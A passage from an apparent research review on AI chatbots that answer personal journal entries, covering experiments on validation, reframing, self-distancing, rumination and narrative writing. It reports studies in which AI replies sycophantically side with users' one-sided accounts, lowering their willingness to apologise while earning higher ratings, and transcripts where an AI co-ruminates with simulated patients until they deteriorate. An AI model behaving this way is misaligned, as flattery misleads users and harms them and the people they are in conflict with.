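| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are smaller for real conflicts, as expected when people know the whole story and have had time to make up their minds. But half a point is still a noticeable drop in willingness to make peace after one short chat. Half of the people who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproving replies.

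People preferred the AI that had this effect on them. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix the problem, since the replies that mislead users also encourage them to return.

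The experiment with labels suggests that reminding people they are talking to a machine won't solve the problem. People rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their minds just as much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues added this experiment for the final version of their paper. An earlier version with the same title (2025) reported only the other two experiments.

The tone of the reply made no difference to people's judgements either. That is better news for journals that answer, because it means the damage came from approving of what people had done, not from warmth. A reply can validate people by comforting them ("That sounds like a miserable evening") or by siding with them in a quarrel after hearing only their account ("You were right to walk out"). These experiments provide evidence against only the second kind of validation.

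They also can't show how an approving reply compares with no reply. Every AI either approved or disapproved, so criticism may account for some of the gap by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. If that holds for journals, a writer could take even a plain paraphrase of an angry entry as approval.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. The forum had judged the people in the imagined conflicts to be at fault, but nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have owed no apology. The experiment measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they later did.

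### A chatbot built to challenge beliefs

Menzel and colleagues tried to build a chatbot that would not default to validating users. Their phone app, overit, talks with people about a breakup for around 20 minutes. It asks what happened, looks for a belief that may be keeping the distress going, such as "I'm not good enough", and explores the evidence for and against it. Then it asks "what if" questions that suggest other explanations, and finally helps the user put into words what has changed.

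The app runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses the model twice at every turn. One copy writes the reply and gets only the instructions for the current stage. The other checks the conversation against a list of milestones, such as whether the user has really considered another interpretation. The conversation can't move past its second stage until the checking copy confirms that a core belief to work on has been found. This way, the copy that writes the replies doesn't have to keep track of the whole method.

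In the trial, 121 people were assigned to the app and 133 to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. They were American and British adults whose relationships had ended, on average, about a year and a half earlier. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the app group and 3.7 in the control group, from a starting level of about 36. Menzel and colleagues report this as d = 0.70, dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of the changes. Dividing by the spread of starting scores instead gives about 0.5.

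By about five weeks, scores had fallen 9.8 points among the app's users and 7.3 in the control group, and the effect had shrunk to 0.26. The gap narrowed because the control group kept improving; the app's users did not relapse. On Rimé's distinction, that looks more like recovery than relief, since relief should have worn off. The app may have helped people get sooner to a point they would have reached anyway, which would still be worth 20 minutes' effort.

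The trial can't show that reframing was responsible. The control group had no conversation and did no writing, so any chance to go over the breakup might have produced the same benefit. Users also rated the app's empathy 6.3 out of 7, so comfort may have contributed. A third of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up. Only the app's users saw their distress score, converted to a "recovery score" out of 100, and seeing it could have influenced how they answered the same questions a week later. Menzel and colleagues point out most of these problems and recommend testing the app against a chatbot that only offers support.

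People who reported a sudden insight improved more, and this accounted for about a third of the app's effect. As with the heart patients' choice of words, the link doesn't show that the insights caused the improvement.

One user realised that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship" and concluded that the fault lay with the former partner. That may be true, and it must have been a relief, but the chatbot had heard only one side and had been instructed to listen for self-blame. A new interpretation can flatter the user as much as agreement can, and a fall in distress doesn't show whether the interpretation was accurate or merely flattering.

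### Reframing an entry by rewriting it

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reframing in a personal journal. In summer 2024, 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience under instructions adapted from Pennebaker's. GPT-4o then identified negative patterns of thinking in the text, challenged them, and produced a more constructive version in the writer's own voice. The writers saw only this final version, so they received the reframing and the rewriting together.

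| Rating | Average change after reading the AI's version |
| --- | --- |
| Negative feelings (1–5) | −0.61 |
| Positive feelings (1–5) | +0.05 |
| Intensity of emotion (1–10) | −1.39 |
| Text reflects who I am now (1–5) | −1.29 |
| Text reflects who I want to be (1–5) | +0.61 |
| Text feels like mine (1–5) | −1.93 |

The fall in negative feelings is hard to interpret because the study had no control group. The researchers also took their "before" ratings straight after the writing, when mood is usually at its lowest. Some of the improvement would probably have happened if people had just sat quietly for the same few minutes. Even if the AI caused all of it, a better mood minutes after a reply only shows relief, and the study took no later measurement to test for recovery.

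The interviews are more useful because they show how reframing goes wrong. One student's visa prevented him from visiting his family. The AI had him write that he could find ways to stay connected and supported, which he dismissed as "empty talk". Another participant compared it to ranting to a friend who answers with advice. That sometimes helps, the participant said, but "sometimes it just feels patronizing". A third said the AI's relentless optimism ended up "making my dark side seem even darker".

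Others found the new version helpful. One woman saw her situation as an opportunity for the first time, and a man who felt he had failed a neighbour was glad to read that the community shared the responsibility. Several people valued the parts that only restated their feelings accurately. One noticed the word "often", which was truer than the absolute statement she had expected. She said that being understood already made the problem seem smaller.

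These comments support the idea that a new interpretation needs some acknowledgement with it, but they also suggest that the acknowledgement has to be specific. The visa student's rewritten entry was full of positive language and still felt invalidating, because it ignored the one fact that mattered. Yang and colleagues found that writing in the first person made the AI's mistakes worse. A participant who objected to having words put in her mouth said she was "open to suggestions from another voice". A separate reply would give her that and leave her entry as she wrote it.

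### The missed promotion

Suppose the woman who lost the job to Colin gets the comforting reply that anyone would be hurt to find out that way after six years. She will probably like it, and it may be the only kind word she hears that evening, since she hasn't told anyone. But it doesn't change why the news hurts. Colin's first team meeting is her equivalent of the second viewing, and the comfort may well have worn off by then.

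A sycophantic reply would tell her that she deserved the job and that the company treated her disgracefully. She might rate that reply even higher. It would also stop her thinking that she should have spoken up, so it could count as an insight by the standards of the breakup trial. But her entry leaves out how good Colin is at his job, who made the decision and whether she ever applied. If the reply makes her surer that she was wronged, she may be less likely to ask her manager what happened, which is the best way to find out.

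The reframing reply suggests that the decision may have had more to do with what the company needed this year. This is kinder to everyone than the sycophantic reply and might be right, but the AI has no more evidence for it. The listeners in the film experiment could point to a real event, Nuremberg, but an AI that has read one short entry can only guess, and she may hear the guess as empty talk.

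But it does have her own words. She suspects the company had made up its mind long before, and if so, speaking up in the spring would probably have made no difference. A reply could acknowledge the group email and the twenty minutes in the car, then ask whether she could have changed a decision that was already made. That would challenge her self-blame without inventing anything about Colin or the company, but it would still rest on a suspicion that only her manager can confirm.

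## Self-distancing and rumination

If the AI asks the woman who missed the promotion whether the company had already decided, she might stop blaming herself, but she might also go over that question at night. Rumination can feel like working something out, and a reply that keeps the subject open could prolong it.

Expressive writing seems to help people see their experience as an observer would, but this distance doesn't always help. In two experiments, students who wrote about their own stress in the third person ended up with more symptoms of depression than students who wrote as "I". Among people who had recently separated from a spouse, those already searching for an explanation did worse if they wrote about their feelings than if they wrote about their day.

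### Stepping back without looking away

Self-distancing differs from avoidance because the person still thinks about the event, but from a different position. The promotion writer would be avoiding the subject if she turned on the television whenever Colin came to mind, and self-distancing if she pictured herself sitting in the car as someone across the road would have seen her.

Self-distancing differs from reframing, though they often happen together. A writer can step back and keep the same interpretation: "She gave them six years and they let her find out from a group email." She can also change the interpretation without stepping back: "I'm still shaking, but it's just hit me that I never told anyone I wanted the job."

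*Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* reports an experiment in which about 380 people reflected on a negative event from everyday life. Some were told to step back from the event, some to look for something good in it, some to do both and some to do neither. Looking for something good raised positive feelings (d = 0.55) and lowered negative ones (d = 0.47). Stepping back had no reliable effect on either, though both results came close to significance (p = .07 and .06). Neither technique changed how strongly people reacted to the event itself.

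So when a writer feels better after a reply that combines an outside view with a kinder interpretation, the kinder interpretation may be the main reason.

### Creating and measuring distance

To help people step back from an event, researchers can ask them to use their own name or "she" instead of "I", to imagine how an observer would see the event, or to look back on it from years in the future. In an experiment in *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures*, people looked at images and wrote about each one for 30 seconds. A cue above the image controlled their wording. One group saw either "I" or "NOT I", another "NOW" or "NOT NOW", and a third "HERE" or "NOT HERE".

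Researchers often measure distance by asking people how much they saw the event through their own eyes and how much they watched it happen to them as an observer would. They also count words like "I", "me" and "my", which people tend to use less when they have stepped back. In the promotion entry, 7 of the 65 words, or about 11%, are of this kind.

Word counts stop being useful once someone has told the writer which pronouns to use. Changing every "I" to "she" would reduce the count of "I" to zero, whether or not the writer saw anything differently. The new pronouns may also affect the rest of the text. Azzam, Jacques and Alves (2021), in *Self-Distancing in Expressive Writing Increases the Use of Positive Emotion Words*, had 110 people write about traumatic events, and those who wrote in the third person used more positive words. They could have felt better about the trauma, or it could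 just be easier to write positively about a character.

### Writing seems to create distance by itself

The best evidence that distance matters in expressive writing comes from people who weren't told to step back. In *Stepping Back to Move Forward*, Park, Ayduk and Kross (2016) ran two experiments in which everyone first reflected on a distressing experience. In the first, participants then wrote for 15 minutes a day on three consecutive days, either about that experience or about something unemotional. The second added a group that thought about the experience for the same amount of time without writing.

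The day after the last session, all participants reflected on the experience again. The expressive writers saw it from a greater psychological distance than the other groups, including the people who had spent the same time thinking about it. Greater distance was associated with weaker emotional reactions to the memory a month later in both experiments, and six months later in the second. Weaker reactions were associated with fewer physical symptoms.

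This could help explain why students who thought privately about their worst experience did so badly in the experiment by Lyubomirsky and colleagues. Someone who only thinks "I was furious" may just become furious again, because they have no written sentence to look at.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the writing but not the distance, so the later steps in the chain have the same weakness as the word-count studies of cognitive processing. Distance also grew most in people whose essays came to use more causal words, fewer negative emotion words and fewer words like "I". Perhaps working out what happened lets people see it from outside. In that case, distance is a sign that the writing has worked, and telling someone to adopt it on the first evening may not achieve much.

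### Third-person writing

In *Self-Distancing May Be Harmful*, Giovanetti, Revord and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of requiring people to self-distance. They expected third-person writing to protect students whose tendency to interpret bad events very negatively made them prone to depression. They thought ordinary expressive writing might make these students brood.

Students wrote for 5 to 10 minutes every day for two weeks about whatever was causing them the most stress, including its causes and "what it means about you and your future". The researchers randomly assigned some to write normally and others to write as if they were characters in a novel, referring to themselves by name and as "he" or "she". The instructions included an example about a student called Jordan who went to the dining hall "to get herself some breakfast".

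The second experiment added a group that listed each day's most stressful event instead of writing essays. The table shows average scores on a 0-to-63 depression questionnaire after the two weeks, adjusted for the students' starting scores.

| Daily task | First experiment (104 students) | Second experiment (77 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person writing | 4.77 | 4.81 |
| Third-person writing | 7.97 | 9.23 |
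| Listing one stressful event | – | 6.57 |

Third-person writing had the worst results in both experiments, the opposite of the prediction. In the second experiment, it was also significantly worse than writing no essays, and the harm was concentrated in the students it was meant to protect. First-person writing was not reliably better than listing events (p = .10).

These scores are low, and most students in every group probably had few symptoms. The first experiment's averages and standard errors imply a test result of about F = 18, but the published result is F = 5.51, so the difference may be less certain than the averages suggest. The second experiment's figures are consistent, but each of its groups had only about 26 people.

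Other research is mixed. Giovanetti and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote from their own perspective ruminated more and felt worse than people who wrote from a distance. They also cite experiments in which taking an outside view did not reduce shame or guilt. In another study they cite, people who recalled being socially excluded felt worse for longer if they pictured it as an observer.

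Whether self-distancing helps may therefore depend on the emotion. Imagining an observer could calm someone who is angry or frightened, but a humiliated person is already imagining one and fears what that observer thinks. The promotion writer learned the news at the same moment as "everyone" and then had to congratulate Colin, so asking her to watch that scene from across the office might be unkind. Writing in the third person can also make a passing complaint sound like a settled fact, as when "I always get passed over" becomes "Jordan always gets passed over."

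That explanation is a guess, and the length of the task could matter just as much. Writing in the third person for two weeks is very different from coming to see an event with more distance after three days of ordinary writing. But the experiments are a good reason for an AI journal not to retell people's entries in the third person.

### Searching for meaning after a separation

Rumination is the most plausible reason why expressive writing might harm some people. The trial researchers cite most often for this is *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation* (Sbarra, Boals and colleagues, 2013), which involved 90 people, 32 of them men, who had physically separated from a spouse about three months earlier on average.

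The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three writing tasks, which they did for 20 minutes a day on three consecutive days. One group did ordinary expressive writing about the relationship. Another also wrote about their feelings but had to tell the story of the marriage with a beginning, a middle and an end. The third wrote about their daily activities, leaving out emotions and opinions.

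About eight months later, people who had been searching for meaning in the separation were in a worse emotional state if they had done either kind of expressive writing, although the researchers had expected the story task to be especially good for them. High ruminators, the people who tended to brood about the separation, reported the least distress if they had done neutral writing. For people who weren't brooding, it made little difference which task they did.

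In the Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some*, Sbarra's explanation is that people who keep going over a failed marriage will only become more distressed if told to go over it again. He says they need to get out of their heads and start organising their lives. Writing about errands and appointments may have helped them start doing that.

If Sbarra is right about neutral writing, the trial doesn't establish whether expressive writing did any harm. High ruminators did worse with expressive writing than with neutral writing, but if listing errands helped them, expressive writing could have had no effect and still looked harmful by comparison. Sbarra says researchers still need to compare neutral writing with no journaling. Bourassa, Manvelian and colleagues (2017), in *Tell me a story*, nevertheless describe the effects on this sample as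 iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment caused the harm.

The study was also small, with 90 people in three groups of about 30. If half of them were high ruminators, the important comparison involves about 15 people per task. Sbarra came up with his explanation after seeing a result he hadn't predicted.

*Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* (Yang and Li, 2020) describes two earlier trials that found the opposite. In one, expressive writing reduced depression six months later, apparently because people brooded less. In the other, the people who brooded most had lower depression scores after writing than those who brooded less.

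These results may differ because the effect of writing depends on whether the event is over. Three months after moving out, many people are still dealing with lawyers, money and children, so any explanation they reach may soon be out of date. In the Serbian trial, where writing temporarily raised stress, people were writing about a pandemic they were still living through. Nobody has tested this directly, but a study could easily do so by randomly assigning people to write soon after a separation or a year later.

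### Training ruminators to write differently

Yang and Li thought habitual ruminators might benefit from writing if they learned a better way to do it. They gave 70 Chinese students a questionnaire, picked out 22 who often had negative repetitive thoughts and seldom had positive ones, and randomly assigned 20 of them to training or a waiting list. One person on the waiting list dropped out.

The training took half an hour a week for five weeks. In the first two sessions, the students wrote about a very upsetting event and then about any good that had come of it, such as a strength they hadn't known they had. In the next two, they relived happy events in writing, and in the last, they practised the same style on any event they chose. From the second week, the experimenter gave them feedback. For example, the experimenter told two students who had only described events to add their thoughts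 and feelings, and they did.

After five weeks, the trained students ruminated less, were less depressed and were more satisfied with life, while the students on the waiting list hadn't changed. The reported effect sizes within the trained group range from 0.87 to 4.42, which are implausibly large for five half-hours of writing.

Part of the improvement probably came from the homework. Every day, the students wrote down a happy and an unhappy event and thought about them using statements from the positive half of the rumination questionnaire, such as "How wonderful life is". Yang and Li then used the same questionnaire to measure whether positive thinking had increased. The students also had a counsellor's attention, while the other group had no such attention and no writing task.

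The results are still encouraging for journals that answer, because each student got feedback on their own writing, and an AI journal could give similar feedback. But the training mostly taught reframing, so it is weak evidence that ruminators need more distance, and ten students are too few to show that the feedback mattered.

### What a listener does to distance

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, so helping someone else may be good practice in stepping back. Dore (2017) argues that giving support lets people take another person's perspective, which creates distance, while receiving support can draw their attention to their own problems. Someone who writes in a journal that an AI answers only receives support.

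Diary studies also suggest that talking about a bad event doesn't reliably calm people down. *Ease of mind or ties that bind* (Rauers and Riediger, 2022) describes one study in which people's feelings were no different after they told someone about an event, another in which their feelings were stronger, and a third in which the emotion lasted longer. People are more likely to talk about events that upset them badly, though, so talking may not have caused the stronger or longer-lasting emotions.

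The focus of a conversation about a bad experience seems to matter more than whether the conversation happens. Lee, Orvell and colleagues (2020), in *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts*, had people chat online about a bad experience. Prompts led some to recount the event and its emotional details, and others to reconstrue it, or think about it from a broader perspective. Those who reconstrued it felt less bad and had a stronger sense of closure.

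They also more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". A sentence like this presents a private misfortune as something that happens to everyone, which may be a gentler way to gain distance than writing about oneself in the third person. But the broader view was partly a new interpretation, so this experiment can't separate the effects of distancing and reframing. It also doesn't show whether recounting was worse than not chatting at all.

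### Friends who go over problems together

Psychologists use the term co-rumination for friends repeatedly talking at length about a problem's causes and consequences and how bad it feels. Surveys link the habit to closer friendships, but also to more depression and emotional exhaustion. *More benefits than costs* points out that because these surveys mostly compare people who co-ruminate a lot with people who don't, it's unclear whether a person who starts doing it more will become more depressed. Depressed people may co-ruminate more because they have more to talk about.

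In *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues ran an experiment with 172 pairs of friends at an American university. One friend in each pair, chosen at random, described their most stressful current problem, and the pair discussed it for eight minutes. The researchers told 82 pairs to talk as they naturally would, and the other 90 to stay on the problem, go over it several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and discuss the negative emotions in depth.

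| Average rating by both friends (1–7) | Natural conversation | Co-rumination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt stressed and upset | 1.92 | 2.62 |
| Ruminated during the conversation | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| Friend was understanding and caring | 6.24 | 6.44 |

Co-rumination was more upsetting, which at least shows that the survey results don't only reflect differences between people. The increase in rumination is less informative because one of the four items measuring it was "I kept going over and over the same thing", which the researchers had told people to do.

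Listeners found their friends warmer after co-ruminating, but people with the problem found their friends very understanding whether or not they co-ruminated. If the same is true of conversations with an AI, the user is harmed emotionally and nobody benefits, because the AI, as the listener, has no friendship to enjoy.

Among women who described a problem, co-rumination also produced a greater rise in the blood vessels' resistance to flow, which Tudder and colleagues interpret as a sign of threat. But they measured it in the first minute, before the pair had time to go over the problem repeatedly, so the women may have been dreading the task they had just been given. The main pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how demanding people found the instructions.

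An eight-minute laboratory conversation can't show whether co-rumination makes people depressed. The natural conversations may also have been similar to the co-ruminating ones, since women who described a problem reported ruminating just as much in both. Ordinary sympathy between friends may already involve a lot of repeated discussion of the same problem.

### An AI that is always ready to listen

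An AI can prompt either kind of conversation. "How did it feel when you were sitting in the car?" invites the promotion writer to recount, as does the natural follow-up about how it felt to get home and say nothing. "If a friend had written this entry, what would you tell her?" encourages her to take an outside view and puts her in the position of giving support.

*CyberSelf* (2026) describes a much more elaborate version of that question. In virtual reality, an AI model plays a double with the user's face and cloned voice. The double describes the user's own problem, and the user gives it advice. After a session, people were less anxious and more hopeful. The experiment compared the full double with text-only and text-and-voice versions. Everyone talked to an AI, so any conversation might have produced these gains. The questionnaires for this session measured mood, anxiety, hope and resilience,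 but not whether people had stepped back from the problem or stopped ruminating about it.

The danger with an AI is that nothing ends the conversation, whereas a friend gets tired, changes the subject or has to leave. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, participants turned to AI late at night or while waiting for treatment, and liked controlling the pace. The researchers warn that this control may encourage "over analysis or even maladaptive spirals", because no therapist is there to decide when to move on.

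*Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes one person who felt better briefly after using AI but still had the same uncertainty. Another reported talking to AI for more than 12 hours a day and neglecting sleep, meals and family. Such posts show that extreme use exists, but people with uneventful habits have little reason to post about them.

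Researchers have seen something like co-rumination in tests with simulated patients. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) examined transcripts in which the patient's state had deteriorated severely and identified co-rumination as the main cause. The AI kept exploring the patient's metaphors until it treated them as real, and one patient concluded that they were "strapped into" a device that ran on their own life. However, a simulated patient may follow a bad line of conversation more readily than a person would. The researchers also chose these transcripts because they had gone wrong, so the AI may have dwelt on problems just as much in conversations that ended well.

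Very few studies measure rumination in real people who talk to an AI. Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues did so in *Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students*, using eight structured ChatGPT sessions on skills such as problem-solving, mindfulness and preventing a return to rumination. They compared 15 students in the programme with 15 who received nothing, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a course in coping skills. It also provides little evidence about open-ended journaling, which has no lesson plan.

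Experiments on venting are closer to what people do with a journal. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, had 279 people vent and receive replies written by an AI. Some believed an AI was helping them, and others believed a human was. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups, but everyone vented, so the study doesn't show that venting caused the drop. It also doesn't show that people stopped going over the problem, since they could have kept doing so while feeling less stressed.

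The breakup app contrasts with the separation trial because its users also went over a lost relationship but ended up less distressed than the control group. Their breakups were much older on average, and the app pushed them towards a new interpretation. Menzel and colleagues also capped the conversation at 18 turns and had the app finish with a "warm, definitive closure message". They checked whether the benefit depended on attachment style, time since the breakup and several other factors, but not on rumination. So it isn't known whether the app would have helped the people who did worst in the separation trial, or whether it would still have worked if users could have continued for as long as they wanted.

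## Narrative construction: whose story gets written

Someone who goes over the same problem every night may find it easier to stop once they have turned it into a story with a beginning and an end. The evidence is mixed. Students who listed their thoughts and feelings about a trauma got no measurable benefit, but in another experiment, instructions to write a story worked no better than ordinary expressive writing instructions.

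An AI can help someone tell a story by asking about the missing parts, as a good listener does. It can also write some of the story. In a large experiment on gratitude writing, people found an AI's wording easier to use than its questions. Their mood also improved slightly more when they got wording rather than questions, but they gave themselves less of the credit for the text.

### Why a story might be easier to set aside

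*Effects of Writing About Traumatic Experiences* (Smyth, True and Souto, 2001) describes a theory in which upsetting memories start out in pieces, such as an image, a feeling in the stomach or a recurring thought. These pieces don't fit with the rest of what people remember about their lives. According to the theory, putting them into words, in order, makes the event easier to summarise and store, and the distress falls.

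Colin's name, the car and the word "congratulations" might each remind the woman who missed the promotion of the whole evening. If she had made the evening into a story, she could sum it up as "I missed a promotion I'd never properly asked for" and think about something else.

An account can explain a result without telling a story, as in "I never properly asked", or tell a story without explaining the result, as in "The email came, I congratulated him, I sat in the car". Most accounts that people find satisfying do both, so it is hard to test narrative construction separately from cognitive processing.

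### Stories against lists

Smyth and colleagues tried to separate the effect of telling a story from the effect of its contents. They randomly assigned 116 students to three writing tasks. One group wrote the story of the most traumatic event of their lives, including what led up to it, what happened, what followed and how it turned out. Another group listed their feelings, thoughts and physical sensations about such an event under separate headings. The control group described their plans for a week. Everyone wrote once, for 20 minutes, and the researchers phoned them weekly for the next five weeks.

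The lists were about as long, personal and emotional as the stories. Raters who didn't know the writers' instructions gave the stories 5.15 out of 6 for narrative structure and the lists 3.71, so the groups differed mainly in how well they organised the material.

| Measure over the next five weeks | Story writers compared with the other groups |
| --- | --- |
| Symptoms of illness | No reliable difference |
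| Cutting back on activities because of symptoms | Less |
| Unwanted thoughts about the event | No reliable difference |
| Trying to avoid thinking about the event | More |

The list writers did not differ from the control group on any of these measures. Smyth and colleagues concluded that expressing thoughts and feelings may not be enough and that people may need to form a story.

One good result out of four is weak support for that conclusion. The story writers had as many symptoms as everyone else, though the symptoms interfered less with their daily lives. The theory also predicts fewer unwanted thoughts, and that didn't happen. The extra avoidance doesn't fit the theory either, because people who have set an event aside shouldn't have to work at not thinking about it. Smyth and colleagues suspect that a single session stirs up the memory without giving people time to get used to it.

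They also had no group with ordinary expressive writing instructions, so the experiment can't show whether stories help or lists hinder. Danoff Burg, Mosher and colleagues made that comparison in *Does narrative writing instruction enhance the benefits of expressive writing?* They randomly assigned 101 students to write a story about stressful events, follow the standard instructions or do neutral writing, in two 20-minute sessions. A month later, both expressive groups were less stressed and less depressed than the neutral writing group, but they did not differ from each other.

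One experiment suggests that a story is necessary, and the other that asking for one is pointless. Both could be right if people tend to form a story unless the instructions stop them. Even the lists had a fair amount of narrative structure, and Smyth and colleagues kept to one session partly because they thought the list writers might form a story if they had more. But the benefits differed, since the story writers in the first experiment reported a change in daily activities, while the benefits in the second were in mood and stress, with no change in the use of health care.

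In the second experiment, people whose essays had more narrative structure gained more in mental health. Instructions to write a story increased narrative structure but didn't produce larger gains. Perhaps people who are already recovering find it easier to write an orderly account. Or the instructions may have helped a little, but with about 34 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

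Asking people to write a story doesn't always make their account more coherent. *The effects of narrative framing of own broken love* reports an experiment that asked 199 people to frame their own breakup as a story and gave 208 a control task. The story group's later explanations of the breakup were only slightly more coherent than the control group's (2.95 against 2.75, p = .075). People who actually wrote in story form gave clearly more coherent explanations, but they may already have been better at explaining things. In *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation*, the story task didn't protect people who were searching for meaning.

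### A coherent story can be false

*Be coherent and become heard* (Vanaken and Hermans, 2020) divides coherence into context, chronology and theme. Roughly, a coherent account makes clear when and where things happened, in what order, and what the story is about. Researchers who score stories for coherence don't check whether they are true, so a coherent story can be false. It also doesn't need a happy ending.

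The promotion writer could write a very coherent story in which Colin played golf with the boss all spring, the two of them settled the promotion by June, and the email was a formality. She has no evidence for any of it. She could also write, "I hinted, Colin asked, and now I work for him", which is coherent and possibly true, but not at all cheerful. In her original entry she sticks to what she knows, but the result is less coherent because she jumps from the email to the car to the spring and never settles on a reason.

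In the experiment with lists, Smyth and colleagues told the story writers to finish with how the event was resolved or what they had done to deal with it, so any benefit could have come from finding an ending instead of from putting events in a coherent order. Someone whose trouble is still going on has no ending yet, so an AI that insists on one is asking her to make it up.

Telling her story coherently may not win her much sympathy either. Vanaken and Hermans found that 107 listeners felt more positive towards people who told their memories coherently, and were more willing to support them, but only when the memories were happy.

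### What listeners do to a story

The best argument for a journal that answers is that people tell stories badly when their listener isn't following. Bavelas, Coates and Johnson showed this in *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (2000), in which students told a stranger about a close call, such as a skiing accident.

In their first experiment, some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while a student told them a story. Raters who couldn't see the listener scored how well the student told the story. They gave stories told to these distracted listeners 2.15 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for stories told to attentive ones. Other raters, who read only plot summaries, saw no difference in quality.

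The storytellers knew about the counting, though, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well. In the second experiment, the storytellers didn't know what their listeners were doing. Half of the 24 listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t". These listeners watched the storyteller closely and paid attention to every word, but not to the meaning.

The endings of the stories were affected most. Bavelas and colleagues counted faults such as stopping abruptly, rambling on or explaining why the danger had been real. Stories told to listeners who were counting letters averaged 2.25 faults out of a possible three, while the others averaged 0.40. One man described running from a falling tree when he worked as a logger. At the most dramatic moment, his listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The storyteller faltered, repeated himself and said, "I don't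 know how exciting that is".

The letter-counters still nodded and said "mhm" about 80% as often as other listeners. But responses that fitted only that moment in the story, such as a wince or a phrase that finished the speaker's sentence, fell from 2.21 a minute to 0.08. A journal's replies can also be generic or specific. "That sounds really hard" would suit nearly any sad entry, while "You congratulated him before you'd had time to take it in" would suit only the entry it answers.

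Bavelas and colleagues couldn't show that the missing responses caused the bad endings, because a dull story also gives a listener less to react to. They also warn against treating nods as a worse way of listening, since attentive listeners nod more often than they respond in any other way.

Distraction made these stories worse but not shorter. In an earlier study the researchers cite, it did shorten people's stories about experiences that had made them proud or ashamed. Listeners can also affect how much people interpret what happened. *The development of narrative identity in late adolescence and emergent adulthood* (Pasupathi and Hoyt, 2009) reports three studies with 220 people, which found that young people gave accounts with more meaning and interpretation when they talked to responsive friends.

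A more recent experiment, *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, randomly assigned one friend in each of 128 pairs to listen attentively or while distracted as the other described a recent bad experience over video. Speakers with attentive listeners recalled more during the call. Speakers also gave more facts when listeners contributed more, for instance with questions, empathy or summaries, but the link with interpretations was weaker. It's unclear which came first, because a talkative speaker gives a listener more to respond to.

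This is weaker evidence for a journal that answers than it seems, because writing on a page isn't like talking to a distracted listener. The logger was watching a face that failed to react, while someone writing a diary expects no reaction. The students in Lyubomirsky's experiment who talked into a tape recorder had no listener either, and they did about as well as the writers. Bavelas and colleagues stress that face-to-face conversation differs from written text because both people respond moment by moment. An AI that replies after the entry is finished is too late to improve how that story was told, though it could improve the next one.

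### Help with ideas and help with wording

An AI can also help while someone is writing. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 401 people to one of two kinds of help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person spent at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a reflection on things they were grateful for.

For half of the writers, a side panel showed a question after 20 seconds without typing, such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" For the other half, the AI suggested a continuation in faded text after about one second without typing, and the writer could press Tab to accept it. For example, a person who had just started a letter to "Baba" was offered "thank you for always being there for me". Both groups could also ask for help, which gave the second group writing advice.

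The people who got wording rated the system as easier and more pleasant to use. The people who got questions claimed more ownership on a slider between "me" and "AI". That difference was small (about d = 0.3) and didn't appear in a separate rating of how much the text felt like their own. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how much control they thought they had or who they thought had led the writing.

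Agency varied more within the wording group. People who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of the text (a correlation of −.43) and felt less in control, but they liked the system more. Accepting suggestions may have weakened their sense of ownership, or people who cared less about the letter may have accepted more.

Most people rejected most of the suggested wording. On average, they accepted 12% of suggestions in letters and 18% in reflections. In an older project described by Bui and colleagues, people doing creative and argumentative writing accepted 72% of the suggestions they had asked for. The tasks were different, but people may well be much more willing to use an AI's words when they have asked for them.

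Mood, measured as the balance of positive over negative feelings on a scale from −24 to 24, rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points in the two groups with wording and stayed level or fell slightly in the two with questions. This is weak evidence that the words themselves helped, since people who accepted more of them didn't gain more. The researchers also ran dozens of well-being tests without correcting for the number of tests, and they measured mood only straight after writing.

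The researchers did not directly measure how deeply people reflected. Their closest evidence was what participants chose to mention afterwards, which the researchers sorted into themes with the help of an AI model.

| What participants mentioned | Questions | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with ideas when stuck | 29% | 40% |
| Thinking more deeply | 12% | 2% |
| Generic, repetitive or irrelevant suggestions | 17% | 27% |
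| Interrupted thoughts | 6% | 13% |
| Doubts about authenticity or voice | 5% | 10% |
| AI unavailable or never appeared | 16% | 11% |

The second row is the study's best evidence that questions encourage reflection, even though seven out of eight people who got them didn't mention it. Questions could also be disruptive. One person described pausing to think about a question, which triggered another one. Because the AI failed to appear for some people, the study may underestimate the effects of a reliable version.

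The kind of help made no difference to how much people disclosed, according to ratings by another AI model. But nearly all the texts scored close to the maximum (for feelings, averages of 2.77 and 2.73 out of 3), so a difference would have been hard to detect.

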